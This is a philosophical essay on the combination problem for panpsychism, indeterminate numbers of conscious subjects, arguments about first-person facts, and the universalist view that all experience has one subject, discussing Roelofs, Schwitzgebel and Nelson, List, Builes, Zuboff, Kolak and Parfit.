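Panpsychists face a puzzle similar to the one about the twins, but with billions of subjects instead of two. They have to explain how the experiences of the smallest physical things add up to ours. This is called the combination problem, after a phrase William Seager used in 1995.

Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, sets out the problem by comparing minds with ordinary physical things. Someone who knew all the physical facts about the parts of a brain could see why the whole has its shape and weight. A panpsychist wants the facts about the experiences of those parts to explain the person's experience in the same way. James thought that feelings could not combine like this. We can easily think of Ruth's total experience as containing a visual experience, but nobody supposes that she contains a little subject who has only that experience.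 Panpsychists have to explain how subjects combine as well as how experiences do.

Opponents of combination differ in how much they deny. Barnett denies that a conscious being has any parts. Putnam, in his rule about swarms of bees, denies only that a conscious being has conscious parts. Someone could allow conscious parts and still deny that their experiences explain the experience of the whole. A panpsychist who wants the experiences of particles to explain ours must reject all three denials.

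Panpsychists could use unity between subjects to explain how the experiences of particles combine into the consciousness of a larger thing. If the experiences of two particles are unified, a further experience subsumes both. That experience belongs to the larger thing that the particles make up, which shares each particle's experience. The larger thing's consciousness would then consist only of its parts' experiences and the unity between them.

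Sam Coleman objects by imagining two subjects, one who experiences only blue and one who experiences only red. He argues that a larger subject with both points of view would have to experience blue to the exclusion of everything else and also red to the exclusion of everything else. Roelofs answers that the first subject's lack of red does not mean that its blue feels as though it excludes red. A house can contain asbestos even if some of its rooms do not. Each colour may seem to fill the world before the subjects combine, but once the colours are unified, neither would seem that way to anyone.

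This answers the charge of incoherence, but panpsychists still need to say which particles have unified experiences. If all of them do, galaxies and crowds would apparently be conscious as well as people. If only some do, something must distinguish the ones in a living brain. Roelofs addresses this and related problems, such as why human experience does not seem to consist of billions of tiny pieces. But Roelofs defends only the possibility of combination and does not claim that people in fact have conscious particles or organs.

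### Between one mind and many

If two minds could gradually become one, there might be stages at which it was unclear how many there were. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) explore this in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* with what they call an ancillary mind, adapted from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer named Aleph orbits a planet and communicates constantly with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious. There would then be one mind if the robots only relayed sights and sounds to Aleph, and 200 if the robots did all the thinking and Aleph only passed on their messages.

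The interesting systems are in between. Suppose twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or the weighted average, 54 per cent, and send the result back. The four dissenting robots might then adopt Aleph's figure or move partway towards it. Similarly, if a robot plans to pick one flower and Aleph plans to have it pick another, the robot might follow whichever plan is stronger.

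If the signals are so sparse that each robot has to interpret them as it would a colleague's advice, there seem to be 201 minds. If they are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where any step of the thinking occurs, there seems to be one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that with an intermediate degree of connection there would be no definite number of minds. It would then be indeterminate whether Aleph, when it checked what a robot believed about the flowers, was introspecting or communicating with someone else.

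The system might change abruptly at some point, as water does when it freezes. But there seems to be no reason to expect every such system to do so, let alone at exactly the right point. Someone could also hold that only the number of subjects changes abruptly. One trivial connection could then turn 201 streams of consciousness into one while the robots went on saying the same things about their experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible, but it is possible, and it will trouble a dualist less than someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system functions.

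In a later paper, *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) make the case more generally. They define a subject narrowly, as a single stream of consciousness, and borrow a case from Roelofs in which someone joins two brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. Either the number of subjects is the same throughout, or there were never any subjects, or the number changes suddenly, or it changes gradually. They favour a gradual change, because each new connection makes only a tiny difference to the brains.

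They note that Roelofs avoids this conclusion by holding that every collection of things is a subject, so the number of subjects never changes. Christof Koch expects the number to change suddenly. Mind Matters (2025) quotes him telling the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor that if enough fibres joined their two brains, "Mike will disappear. Christof will disappear", leaving one consciousness with four hemispheres. Egnor brought up the Hogan twins, whose brains are connected although they seem to be two people. Koch could reply that the connection is too thin to merge them. But integrated information theory does not allow conscious systems to overlap, so if the theory is right and the twins are two subjects, they cannot share a pain.

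In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's best example, two aliens each have a million experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects. In a second case, they share a million experiences, but the experiences of one green dot and one red dot are not unified with each other. This seems to be one subject who is very slightly disunified. If the first arrangement slowly turned into the second, there would be a stage at which neither "one" nor "two" was clearly correct. Someone could keep the number definite by counting two overlapping streams throughout, just as two sets that share nearly all their members are still two sets. But then a single unshared dot would be enough to make two subjects out of what is, for every practical purpose, one.

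Schwitzgebel applies the argument to AI in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely for use by many processes. An AI system might have several separate or partly overlapping workspaces, so that some information reaches only some of its processes. If such a system were conscious, its experiences might be only partly unified, and there might be no definite number of subjects.

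Many people will find half a subject, or a number of subjects between one and two, inconceivable. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as Hurley did about partial unity, that nobody should expect to imagine such a case in one unified act. A creature whose own consciousness was only partly unified might imagine it, in an equally disunified way. This reply seems right, but it shows only that our failure to imagine such cases isn't evidence against them. The argument for them depends on the assumption that consciousness has a complex basis that changes by degrees.

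That assumption is harder to accept if, as some panpsychists think, phenomenal unity is a basic feature of the world. If nothing basic can be vague, as many philosophers hold, then it is never vague whether two experiences are unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that unity could still come in exact degrees, so that two experiences might be partly unified, to a precise degree. The number of subjects might then be an exact fraction, although they admit that it is not obvious what would make it 0.8 and not some other number.

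## Whether there are facts that hold only from one's own perspective

Suppose someone listed every subject and everything each of them is experiencing. Ruth could read the list, find an entry for a woman on a railway platform with a sore knee, and still seem to learn something when she realised that she was that woman.

Thomas Nagel raised this puzzle in 1965. He imagined a description of the whole world that used no indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when. The description would cover every physical thing and every person, including Thomas Nagel, with all their memories, thoughts and sensations. Yet it seemed to leave out which of these people he was. By this he meant that he was the subject of these experiences and that this body was his. He was not referring to what people convey when they introduce themselves, which anyone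 could put in other words.

Someone who reads a description of the world without indexicals (words such as "I" and "here") can normally use clues, such as a name or a memory, to work out which person in it they are. In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Builes imagines a case without these clues. He wakes without memories in a locked room in New York, while an exact duplicate of him wakes in an exactly similar room in Australia. Both men may know every fact that can be stated without indexicals, including that one of them is in New York and the other in Australia. Neither can work out which he is, because whatever one sees or infers, the other does too. David Lewis made a similar point with two gods who live on different mountains. Each knows everything that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is.

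A third-person fact, such as that David Builes is in New York, is the same whoever considers it. "I am in New York" or "I am in pain" would express a first-person fact if no description without "I" could express the same fact. Hardly anyone disputes that a person who knew every third-person fact, but not which person he was, would be ignorant of something. Philosophers disagree about whether he would be missing a special first-person fact.

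### List's argument against physicalism

The philosopher Christian List thinks that there are first-person facts and that physicalists cannot account for them. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, argues as follows:

1. Some facts about experience are first-person facts.
2. Physical facts are third-person facts.
3. Third-person facts do not fix first-person facts.
4. So the physical facts do not fix all the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

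The third premise is hard to deny if there are any first-person facts. If we move from the perspective of the man in New York to that of his duplicate, every third-person fact stays the same, but "I am in New York" changes from true to false.

The second premise depends on what counts as physical. Physicists have mostly tried to describe the world independently of who is observing it. List mentions exceptions, such as QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that puts the observer at the centre, but they are not textbook physics. Tim Crane and Robert Howell would count some facts as physical even though one can learn them only by having a certain experience. But Howell says that these facts resemble indexical facts only superficially. List thinks that anyone who calls first-person facts physical has already given up physicalism in its usual form.

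The first premise is controversial. Many philosophers think that "first-person" describes a way of stating facts and not a kind of fact. When Ruth says "My knee hurts" and her sister says "Ruth's knee hurts", they state the same fact in two ways, much as people can describe the same liquid as water or as H2O. List answers that this does not account for the world as each of us finds it, which is what needs explaining. But this answer repeats the intuition behind Nagel's puzzle, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks the puzzle concerns only how we represent the world.

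List's argument also counts against most forms of dualism, unlike the knowledge argument, which is about a scientist who has never seen colour. Dualists add experiences, or souls that have them, to the physicalist's inventory of the world. But a reader can no more learn whether she is Ruth from the entry "Ruth's soul is in pain" than from "Ruth's brain is in such a state". Nagel noticed this too. A physicalist might find it reassuring. If even a complete inventory of souls leaves out which person the reader is, perhaps it was a mistake to expect that fact in an inventory, just as a street map can show every street without a dot marked "You are here".

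### Four claims that cannot all be true

Accepting first-person facts also has a price, which List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, sets out with four claims that each seem plausible:

1. First-person realism: for any conscious subject, there are first-person facts.
2. Non-solipsism: there is more than one conscious subject.
3. Non-fragmentation: all the facts that hold in any one world can hold together.
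4. One world: reality consists of a single world.

Suppose that Ruth is in pain and her sister is not. If the first two claims are true, reality includes both the fact that Ruth would express by saying "I am in pain" and the fact that her sister would express by saying "I am not in pain". These facts do not both hold from any one perspective. So either a single world contains facts that cannot hold together, which conflicts with the third claim, or the two facts belong to different worlds, which conflicts with the fourth. Any three of the four claims are consistent with one another.

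There would be no conflict if the first-person facts were only facts such as "From Ruth's perspective, it is true to say 'I am in pain'". But that sentence is as true for her sister as it is for Ruth, so List counts it as stating a third-person fact. A reviewer also objected that one can be a realist about something without thinking it irreducible. People who believe in chairs, for example, may think that facts about chairs are really facts about particles. List replies that first-person facts change with the perspective while third-person facts do not, so they cannot be the same facts. This follows from his definitions, but it makes first-person realism more contentious than it seemed. Everyone agrees that people are in pain and can say so using "I", but it is much less obvious that they thereby state an additional fact. Physicalists and most dualists give up the claim that they do, whether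 or not they say so.

Caspar Hare accepts first-person facts but holds that only one perspective supplies them. On his view, the things he is aware of have a special property, presence, which the things other people are aware of lack. If Ruth adopted the view, she would hold that her own pain is present and her sister's is absent, not merely that each pain is present to its owner. List calls this a form of solipsism, because it implies that other people are in pain only in the sense that they function as people in pain do. Hare admits that the view makes history look very odd, because it implies that generations of creatures lived and died before he was born without anything being present. Builes denies that views of this kind turn other people into zombies, creatures with no experience, because Ruth can be more or less accurate when she imagines what it is like to be her sister, but nobody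 could accurately imagine what it is like to be a zombie.

Merlo (2016), in *Subjectivism and the Mental*, defends the related view that a person's own mental states are privileged, but only subjectively. He uses capitals to mark the special character he finds in his own states, so his pains are PAINS and everyone else's are merely pains. He denies that his pains seem special only because they are his, since his shoes are also his and he has no urge to call them SHOES. He thinks it is simply a fact that his mental states are special, but a fact that holds only from his point of view. From Mary's point of view, hers are special and his are not. Similarly, many philosophers think it can simply be a fact that it is raining, although it was not a fact yesterday.

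Kit Fine found it "quite bizarre" that reality should be oriented towards one person. Merlo replies that people accept something just as arbitrary about time and possibility when they think that 2016 is present and 1492 is not, or that this world is actual and one with talking donkeys is not. The comparison helps him, but his position is still hard for others to share, because a reader he persuades must think that her own pains are PAINS and his are not. She must therefore reject the claim that struck him as "clear as daylight". List is unsure which of the four claims Merlo would drop, but is inclined to read him as giving up non-solipsism in a subtle way.

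Kit Fine does not endorse first-person facts, but he thinks that someone who accepts them and is not a solipsist should conclude that reality is fragmented. Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, leans towards this view and explains it by comparing subjects with times. A sunflower may be straight in the morning and bent in the evening. While it is straight, it is straight, full stop, and it is a further fact that it is straight at that time. Similarly, when Ruth looks at a red tulip, the tulip appears red, full stop, and it is a further fact that it appears red from her standpoint. If this holds for every subject, reality includes both the tulip's appearing red and its not appearing red, since someone else is looking the other way. One could then no longer infer from two facts that they hold together.

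Lipman uses the account to restate Nagel's argument that objective descriptions leave something out. A full representation of what it is to see the tulip as red must include the tulip's appearing red. That fact holds only from the standpoints of people having the experience, whereas an objective representation cannot belong to the standpoints of only some subjects. So an objective representation of an experience is always incomplete. Lipman adds that this does not by itself refute physicalism, and that whether it limits science depends on whether science must be objective in this sense. His opponents will probably reject the starting point and say that the tulip appears red only to someone, and never simply appears red.

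List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is one world. *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List 2022) develops a theory in which each subject has a "first-personally centred world", a pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩ in which *w* is the totality of third-person facts and *p* is a first-person perspective on them. Ruth's world and her sister's have the same *w* but a different *p*. Someone given the whole pair could read off the third-person facts, but someone given only *w* could not tell which perspective went with it, which is another form of the third premise of List's argument. On this theory, all these worlds are real, although only one is present to each subject, so Ruth's sister is as real as Ruth. A perspective must also specify more than a location, since it has to settle everything that the subject experiences.

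List suggests that the theory explains the unity of consciousness, because a person's experiences belong together by holding at the same centred world. This redescribes unity but does not help with difficult cases such as the split-brain patient in the keyring trial, since we would first have to know whether she had one such world or two.

### Relative facts and quantum mechanics

In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) point out that List's four claims assume that facts simply hold, rather than holding relative to something. If we drop this assumption, Ruth's being in pain can be a fact relative to Ruth, and it no longer conflicts with her sister's facts. They doubt that this saves first-person facts, however, because the complete set of facts relative to Christian, to John and to Alice would not settle which of them I am.

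The same complaint seems to apply to List's many worlds. Even if the man in New York knew about every centred world and to whom each was present, he would not know which was his own. Builes mentions a similar worry, that believers in first-person facts wanted to be special absolutely, not just relative to one world among many. List could reply that nobody occupies a standpoint outside all the centred worlds. But he seems to adopt such a standpoint himself when he asserts that there are many of them and that all are real.

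DeBrota and List also argue that quantum mechanics, under certain assumptions, conflicts with the same picture of one coherent world whose facts simply hold. They do not claim that consciousness explains quantum mechanics or the reverse. They think that abandoning the picture because of consciousness alone might look ad hoc, and less so if physics also gives a reason to abandon it. This gives some support to abandoning the picture, but not to first-person facts in particular. On Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, some facts hold only relative to observers, but any physical system can be an observer. Physicists could accept such facts without thinking that any fact holds only from a conscious perspective.

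### Why am I this person?

Benj Hellie asks about the person he calls "the Hellie-subject": "why is it me?" He may know that the Hellie-subject has a pain in the right arm and that the Chalmers-subject (the philosopher David Chalmers) has one in the left. But this does not seem to tell him why he feels the first pain and not the second. Hellie calls this the "vertiginous question" and uses it to argue against every theory on which all streams of consciousness are on a par.

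Theories that privilege one perspective do not obviously answer Hellie's question. Hare can say that only one person's experiences are present, but he does not explain why they are Caspar Hare's. List concedes that the question may have no answer, and claims only that a purely third-person theory cannot include the fact that I am having these experiences. Universalists, who think that everyone is the same subject, deny that there is any fact about which conscious being I am. If there is no such fact, Hellie's question is either confused or amounts to asking why the Hellie-subject is the Hellie-subject.

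Chalmers gave a deflationary reply in 2012, arguing that a wholly objective world would contain people with exactly this puzzle. Suppose that there are no first-person facts. The two men in their locked rooms have the same evidence, so we can predict from third-person facts alone that neither will be able to find himself in the description. Both will say that they know everything except who they are. If someone opens the doors, each will say that he has discovered something and will act on it, one by looking for a train to Manhattan and the other by ringing the American embassy. We can explain that too, because people act on the beliefs about themselves that they would express using "I". For example, a man who knows that David has a plane to catch may stay in his chair until he realises that he is David.

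On this account, the ignorance, the discovery and its practical importance would all occur even if there were no first-person facts, so none of them is evidence for such facts. Sailors with a perfect chart can likewise be lost, but they do not conclude that the chart leaves out part of the sea. The same reply applies to Merlo's intuition, since in a wholly objective world each person would still feel only his or her own pains, and philosophers there might well be tempted to write "PAINS".

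Builes objects that this explains the wrong thing. We can predict that various people will say true things using "I", but that is a third-person fact about their sentences, which mentions the word "I" without using it. For all we can deduce from the third-person facts, many people might say "I" truly, David Builes among them, and yet I might not exist. So we should not expect an objective world to have any first-person facts, whether or not its inhabitants could discover them.

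A deflationist, who holds that "I" is just another way of picking out a person, can accept most of this and expect no additional first-person facts. David Builes may be unable to deduce from a description of the world that he himself exists, but it does not follow that David Builes could exist without him.

His other rejoinder is harder to answer. Perhaps the deflationist means that we can predict that there will seem to be first-person facts, and that this undermines our reason to believe in them. But then a physicalist can argue the same way about consciousness. Given only the physical facts, we could presumably predict that people would say they have experiences that physics leaves out. Chalmers does not conclude that there are no such experiences, so he needs to explain why the argument works against first-person facts but not against consciousness.

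The best answer is probably that explaining away Ruth's ache would deny something she feels, whereas explaining away only her first-person facts leaves her the ache, its intensity, and its being hers and not her sister's. It denies only the further fact that she tries to express by saying "and this one is me", and it is hard to see what she would notice if that fact were missing. Merlo might say that the pain would lose its special glow. But Ruth still feels her pain on the deflationary account, so it would hurt her in just the same way.

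Builes also argues from relief. He imagines waking in a hospital without his memory and hearing that there are two patients, David and Bob, and that Bob will have a very painful operation at noon. At noon he feels nothing and says "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that Bob would suffer, so he seems to be thankful for something else. Arthur Prior argued similarly about time. Someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" after a painful experience is not thankful that it ended at 5.23 p.m. on a certain date, since he may have known that beforehand. Prior concluded that there must be facts about what is past and present that a timetable of events leaves out.

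Critics of Prior often cite the parallel as a reason to distrust his argument, because it would make one person's perspective special as well as one moment. Builes accepts both conclusions. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, goes further and argues that anyone who thinks the present is metaphysically special should think the same of the "I", because the main arguments for a special present work better as arguments for the two together. His argument gives someone who rejects both claims no reason to accept either. They can say that relief depends on how we think of a fact as well as on which fact it is. The patient already knew that David would escape the operation, and became thankful when he could think of David as himself.

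## The view that all experience has one subject

In Builes's example, a hospital patient is thankful to be David and not Bob, who will have a painful operation at noon. A universalist, who holds that all experience has one subject, would tell him that he is also Bob and that the operation will hurt him.

Universalism is the view that there is exactly one subject of experience, and that every conscious being, at every place and time, is that subject. Zuboff proposed the name in *One Self* (1990). Daniel Kolak defends much the same view under the name open individualism. In *I Am You* (2004), he finds earlier versions in the Upanishads, in the medieval philosopher Averroes, and among twentieth-century physicists, including Freeman Dyson, who came to the idea as a schoolboy.

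The claim is about numerical identity. On the ordinary view, Ruth is the same subject she was at six, although her size, character and memories have changed. Universalists think Ruth and her sister are also the same subject, as are Ruth and a bat. They are not solipsists, because they think other people's experiences are as real as their own.

Zuboff denies that this would allow telepathy. Ruth will never remember her sister's childhood, and their experiences remain as separate as everyone supposes. He also does not believe in an extra substance, such as a world soul. He remarks that someone who calls several books instances of writing has not posited a strange new book. Erwin Schrödinger, whom Kolak quotes, also rejected the idea that each person is a piece of a larger being, since we could still ask which piece each of us is.

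If everyone's experiences are mine, it may seem that I should be aware of them all at once. Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025), an essay sympathetic to universalism, replies that I need not be. Dreams I have completely forgotten were still mine. Other people's experiences would be mine in the same way, though they may be separated from this one by space rather than time.

The ordinary view, which Kolak calls closed individualism, is that there are many subjects and each lasts through one life. On a third view, which he calls empty individualism and others call no-self, nothing is strictly the same subject from one moment to the next. On this view, whoever wakes tomorrow with Ruth's memories and plans will be Ruth's successor rather than Ruth herself. Universalists agree with the ordinary view that a subject can last, and with the no-self view that bodies and memories cannot be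 what makes it last.

### Exchanging two brains

Zuboff came to universalism through a thought experiment he had in 1961, when he was starting high school and heard that Soviet scientists had tried to exchange the brains of dogs. In it, a mad scientist has removed your brain and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes feed both brains the signals yours would have received in your head, so it seems to you that you are still sitting and reading. The natural thought is that there are two subjects with exactly similar experiences, just as there can be two ashtrays of the same design.

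The scientist now instantly trades a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. You have surely not gone to the far end of the table along with a quarter of your brain, and it makes little sense to say that a quarter of you has. So you are still where you were. The same seems true after he trades the second quarter, the third and the fourth. By then all the matter of your original brain is at the other end. Zuboff's argument can be put like this:

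1. Exchanging the brains a quarter at a time leaves you where you were.
2. Picking up the two whole brains and exchanging them would move you to the other end.
3. The two procedures have the same result and differ only in their history.
4. A difference in history cannot be enough to settle which end you are at.
5. So it was a mistake to think that you were at one end only.

Zuboff concludes that there was one subject, with one experience, in both brains from the start. On this account an experience is a type, like a novel, and a brain that has it is like a copy. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has one novel and one Huck. If someone cuts both copies down the spine and swaps their first halves, as Zuboff has done in front of audiences, the copies change but the novel does not. If one copy burns, Huck continues in the other. Zuboff infers that you could survive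 a meteorite destroying your brain if another brain, anywhere in the universe and at any time, carried on with exactly your experience.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because history often settles which thing is which. Suppose two identical candles are burning at opposite ends of a table. If I swap the candles, the flames change places, but if I exchange their wax and wick a little at a time, the flames stay where they are. The final arrangement is the same either way, but nobody would infer that there had only ever been one flame. Zuboff would say that a subject is different, because it matters to you where you wake. It does matter, but that doesn't show that history is irrelevant to where you wake.

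Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, objects to the step from one type of experience to one token. In his view, two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. So at each stage of the exchange there is an experience at each end of the table, whether we say that the brains have swapped places or only swapped matter. He argues that if exactly similar experiences were one experience, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so added pain could not be an objection to copying it. Whether your brain produced any new experience at 10.32 tonight could also depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state.

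Another of his reasons concerns evidence. If the universe is infinite, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere, including misreading the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because far more observers get the right figure than the wrong one. But if exactly similar experiences count only once, the many correct readings reduce to a few types of experience, as do the rare mistakes, so correct readings would no longer be more frequent.

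Bostrom also suggests a test for whether there are two experiences or one. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires, which someone splits lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Before the split, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs, so there are two computers and two experiences. By this test, the brains on Zuboff's table had two experiences all along, since the scientist could have given them different signals at any time.

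These arguments count against Zuboff's claim about experiences more than his claim about subjects. Bostrom leaves the number of persons open and allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. A universalist could therefore concede there were two experiences on the table. But then the comparison with the novel would no longer support the claim that there was only one subject, and that claim would depend entirely on the puzzle about where you are.

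### The concert and the textbook

Even if exact duplicates are one subject, Ruth and her sister are not exact duplicates. Zuboff therefore imagines the two brains diverging, so that one registers a jab in the back and the other a welcome voice. He then asks which of these experiences you will have next.

Zuboff uses a case adapted from Derek Parfit, in which you can push a button to anaesthetise your corpus callosum for an evening. You have long wanted to hear a concert that is on the radio, but you also have to study some dreary material. You arrange for the music to reach only your right hemisphere and the studying only your left, and you push the button. You would have lived on in either hemisphere if a stroke had destroyed the other, so it is hard to believe that you will experience nothing. It also seems arbitrary to say that you will experience only the concert or only the studying.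 Zuboff argues that you will experience both, although neither experience will include any hint of the other.

Zuboff can reply to the objection that nobody can both enjoy an evening and be bored throughout it. A person can be bored on Monday and happy on Tuesday without contradiction, and he can say that you are similarly happy in one hemisphere and bored in the other. But he must reject the unity thesis, because if you hear the concert and read the textbook with nothing it is like to do both together, a single subject has experiences that are not phenomenally unified. If universalism is true, this is the normal condition of the only subject there is. Any independent grounds for the unity thesis are therefore also grounds for rejecting universalism.

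The case also supports less than Zuboff needs, because it shows at most that two experiences can be yours without being joined. Someone who takes subjects to be human animals, as Bayne does, could agree that you will have both experiences, because both occur in one animal. That would give no reason to think that you also have your neighbours' experiences.

Zuboff also gives more ordinary examples of disconnected experiences that belong to one subject. Brain damage can cut off vision from speech, so that a patient says he is blind while using his eyes to move about and handle things. Hardly anyone thinks there are two subjects in such a case. The fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago has left no trace in your present experience, but the experience was yours. Zuboff argues that memory and the other links between experiences reveal which experiences are yours but do not make them yours.

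### Immediacy

If neither the matter of a brain, nor the content of an experience, nor its links with other experiences makes it mine, something else must. Zuboff thinks that the jab and the voice have just one relevant thing in common, which he calls immediacy. It is the first-person character that an experience has for whoever is having it, the quality of being "mine" and "now". His argument from there is short:

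1. An experience is mine because of its immediacy and for no other reason.
2. Every experience has immediacy.
3. So every experience is mine.
4. Whatever has an experience of mine is me.
5. So every conscious being is me.

Zuboff explains why people miss this by imagining a world where only one red thing has ever existed. Its inhabitants might well assume that anything red must have that object's shape and size. In the same way, he thinks, each of us finds immediacy only in one set of connected experiences and mistakes the connections for part of what makes an experience mine.

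One objection is that many subjects can have experiences with immediacy, just as many things can be red without being one thing. Zuboff has anticipated this. He claims that any being whose experience has immediacy has everything it takes to be you, not that you are the quality of immediacy or that things which share a quality are identical. His argument therefore depends on its first premise, that an experience is mine because it is immediate, and that premise is ambiguous. Immediacy, as he defines it, is immediacy for whoever has the experience. Ruth's ache is immediate for Ruth and her sister's for her sister, but it doesn't follow that both are immediate for one subject, any more than it follows from every child's having a mother that one woman is the mother of them all. If the premise means that an ache is mine because it is immediate for me, it is true, but other people's aches don't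 meet that condition. If it means that an ache is mine because it is immediate for someone, other people's aches do meet the condition, but nobody who believes in several subjects will accept the premise.

The Nautilus essay takes up this objection and asks what the "you" is to whom your experiences are present. It cannot be your body or your memories, if you could survive losing them. That leaves a point of view with no features, exactly like everyone else's, and the author concludes that on the universalist view all these points of view are the same one. But things can be exactly alike and still be more than one. Physicists count two electrons in a helium atom without supposing that either has features that distinguish it from the other. Perhaps points of view cannot be counted the way electrons can, but then it is unclear why there should be only one.

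Zuboff returned to the argument in *Finding Myself* (2025), a book-length defence of universalism with a foreword by Thomas Nagel. In an excerpt in Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, he says the view reverses ordinary thinking. Ordinarily we start with a thing that is me and call an experience mine because that thing has it. Zuboff starts with the experience, whose inherent character makes it mine, and says that this makes whatever is having it me. He also argues in the book that your existence would be wildly improbable on any other view, and he regards this argument as decisive.

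The reversal describes quite well how people know that an experience is theirs. Ruth does not check whose knee it is before deciding that she is in pain. But she also knows that she is "here" without checking a map. So does everyone else, and they are still in different places. Similarly, how Ruth recognises her experiences may not show what makes them hers.

Zuboff also argues from small changes, without using immediacy as a premise. If one of your atoms, genes or memories had been different, he says, you would still have existed, and no less fully. The same holds for each further small change. Enough such changes lead to a being with Ruth's body and memories who would still have been entirely you. Ruth herself then seems to have everything required to be you.

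Arguments of this form have a bad reputation because they can also be used to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald. Zuboff replies that his is different because he doesn't think the changes gradually alter anything that matters to being you. He compares it with the Newtonian argument that earthly and heavenly matter are the same. A cannonball fired faster and faster flies further and eventually orbits like the moon, but its matter doesn't become heavenly at any speed. The reply is fair if the ordinary view is already in doubt. But someone who thinks your identity depends on your atoms, genes and memories taken together will say that each change does matter a little. On that view, for some beings in the middle of the series, it would be neither true nor false that they were you.

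Zuboff rules this out because he thinks an experience is either wholly mine or not mine at all. It does seem that way from the inside, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who think the number of subjects can be indefinite, would not take that as proof. A being in an in-between case could not settle the matter by introspection either, because its experience would seem fully its own whoever it was.

### Borders that are not boundaries

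Kolak reaches the same conclusion by elimination. He distinguishes a border, any difference between people, from a boundary, a border that makes them two persons and not one. He admits that Ruth and her sister have different bodies, places and memories, but asks whether any of these differences is a boundary. He tests them with cases in which one person seems to continue across the border.

Kolak (2004), in *Identity borders*, a later chapter of the book, lists eight candidates for the borders between people, including bodies, places, minds, the unity of consciousness, causal connections and souls. Being in two places at once seems obviously impossible, but everyone believes that a person can exist at two times, even though Ruth as she was a minute ago is gone and a slightly different Ruth has taken her place. Kolak says that to identify the two is already to believe in reincarnation, and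 he sees no reason why one person could not have several incarnations at once as well as in succession.

Edralis's *Awareness Monism (9/11)* describes Memoraids, a disease Kolak invents to examine the psychological border between persons. It slowly replaces the patient's memories and personality with new ones, and a period of intense pain follows. Kolak says that if he had the disease, he would fear the pain and not death. If that reaction is right, he would survive a complete change of mind, so a difference of mind cannot be enough to make two persons.

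The causal border looks more promising for the ordinary view. As Kolak (2004) puts it in *Causal borders*, an underlying causal connection makes all the changes I undergo mine, and no such connection runs between you and me. This would allow Ruth to survive Memoraids without being her sister. But causal connections can branch, as they do when an embryo splits into twins, so they do not always pick out one person.

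Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, argues that even if Kolak is right about each border, it does not follow that there is only one person, since there may be many persons even if no set of conditions tells them apart in every case. Similarly, linguists have no test that always separates a language from a dialect, but Finnish and Portuguese are two languages. Kolak would answer that he mainly wants to explain how we could all be the same person, which requires only that nothing rules it out. But he also claims that this is the best explanation of who we are, and the failure of other accounts is not enough to establish that.

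Thomson (2008), in *Counting subjects*, thinks Kolak's arguments show instead that the subject cannot be counted. Kolak's subject-in-itself has no body, memories or character, and Thomson compares it with the unity that Kant found in the "I think", which is a formal feature of experience and not an object. If he is right, the claim that there is one subject is no better than the claim that there are eight billion, though the human beings who have the experiences can still be counted.

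### Parfit's alternative

Parfit used cases of division for nearly the opposite purpose. Suppose that surgeons move each half of Ruth's brain into a new body, and that two women wake up, each with her character and memories. If only one of the operations had worked, most people would say that Ruth had survived it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two women are different people, so Ruth cannot be both of them.
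2. Nothing makes her one of them and not the other.
3. So she is neither, and nobody after the operation is identical to Ruth.
4. But each woman is related to Ruth just as a sole survivor would have been, so Ruth has lost nothing that matters in survival.
5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thinks that what matters is psychological connection, such as remembering the past and carrying out earlier intentions. Once we know about these connections, he thinks, whether Ruth "really" survives is an empty question. He would say the same about the concert, that one stream will contain the music and the other the studying, and that there is nothing more to find out about which will be yours. Zuboff insists that there must be an answer, because it matters to you, but on Parfit's account we already know everything that matters.

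Kolak (2008), in *Room for a view*, maintains that fission does not destroy personal identity. He accepts the fourth step, that nothing that matters has been lost, but holds that identity is what matters. He concludes that Ruth must be both women and that the first step is false. His argument is as valid as Parfit's, so the choice between them depends on which premise one is readier to give up. David Lewis instead thought that two people had shared one body until the operation. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, contends that no version of Parfit's argument could succeed. If he is right, that removes a rival to universalism but does not support it, since identity could matter even if there were many subjects.

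The Memoraids case was meant to show that Parfit is wrong about memory, and many people will share Kolak's fear of the pain. But most of them will not feel that fear for a stranger who will be in pain tomorrow. Kolak has to attribute this lack of fear to an illusion while using the fear in the Memoraids case as evidence. Zuboff's account of the illusion makes this harder to defend. He thinks natural selection favoured creatures that cared about the future of one organism, whether or not there was a metaphysical difference between subjects. If so, natural selection would have given us the fear in the Memoraids case too, whether or not that fear is correct.

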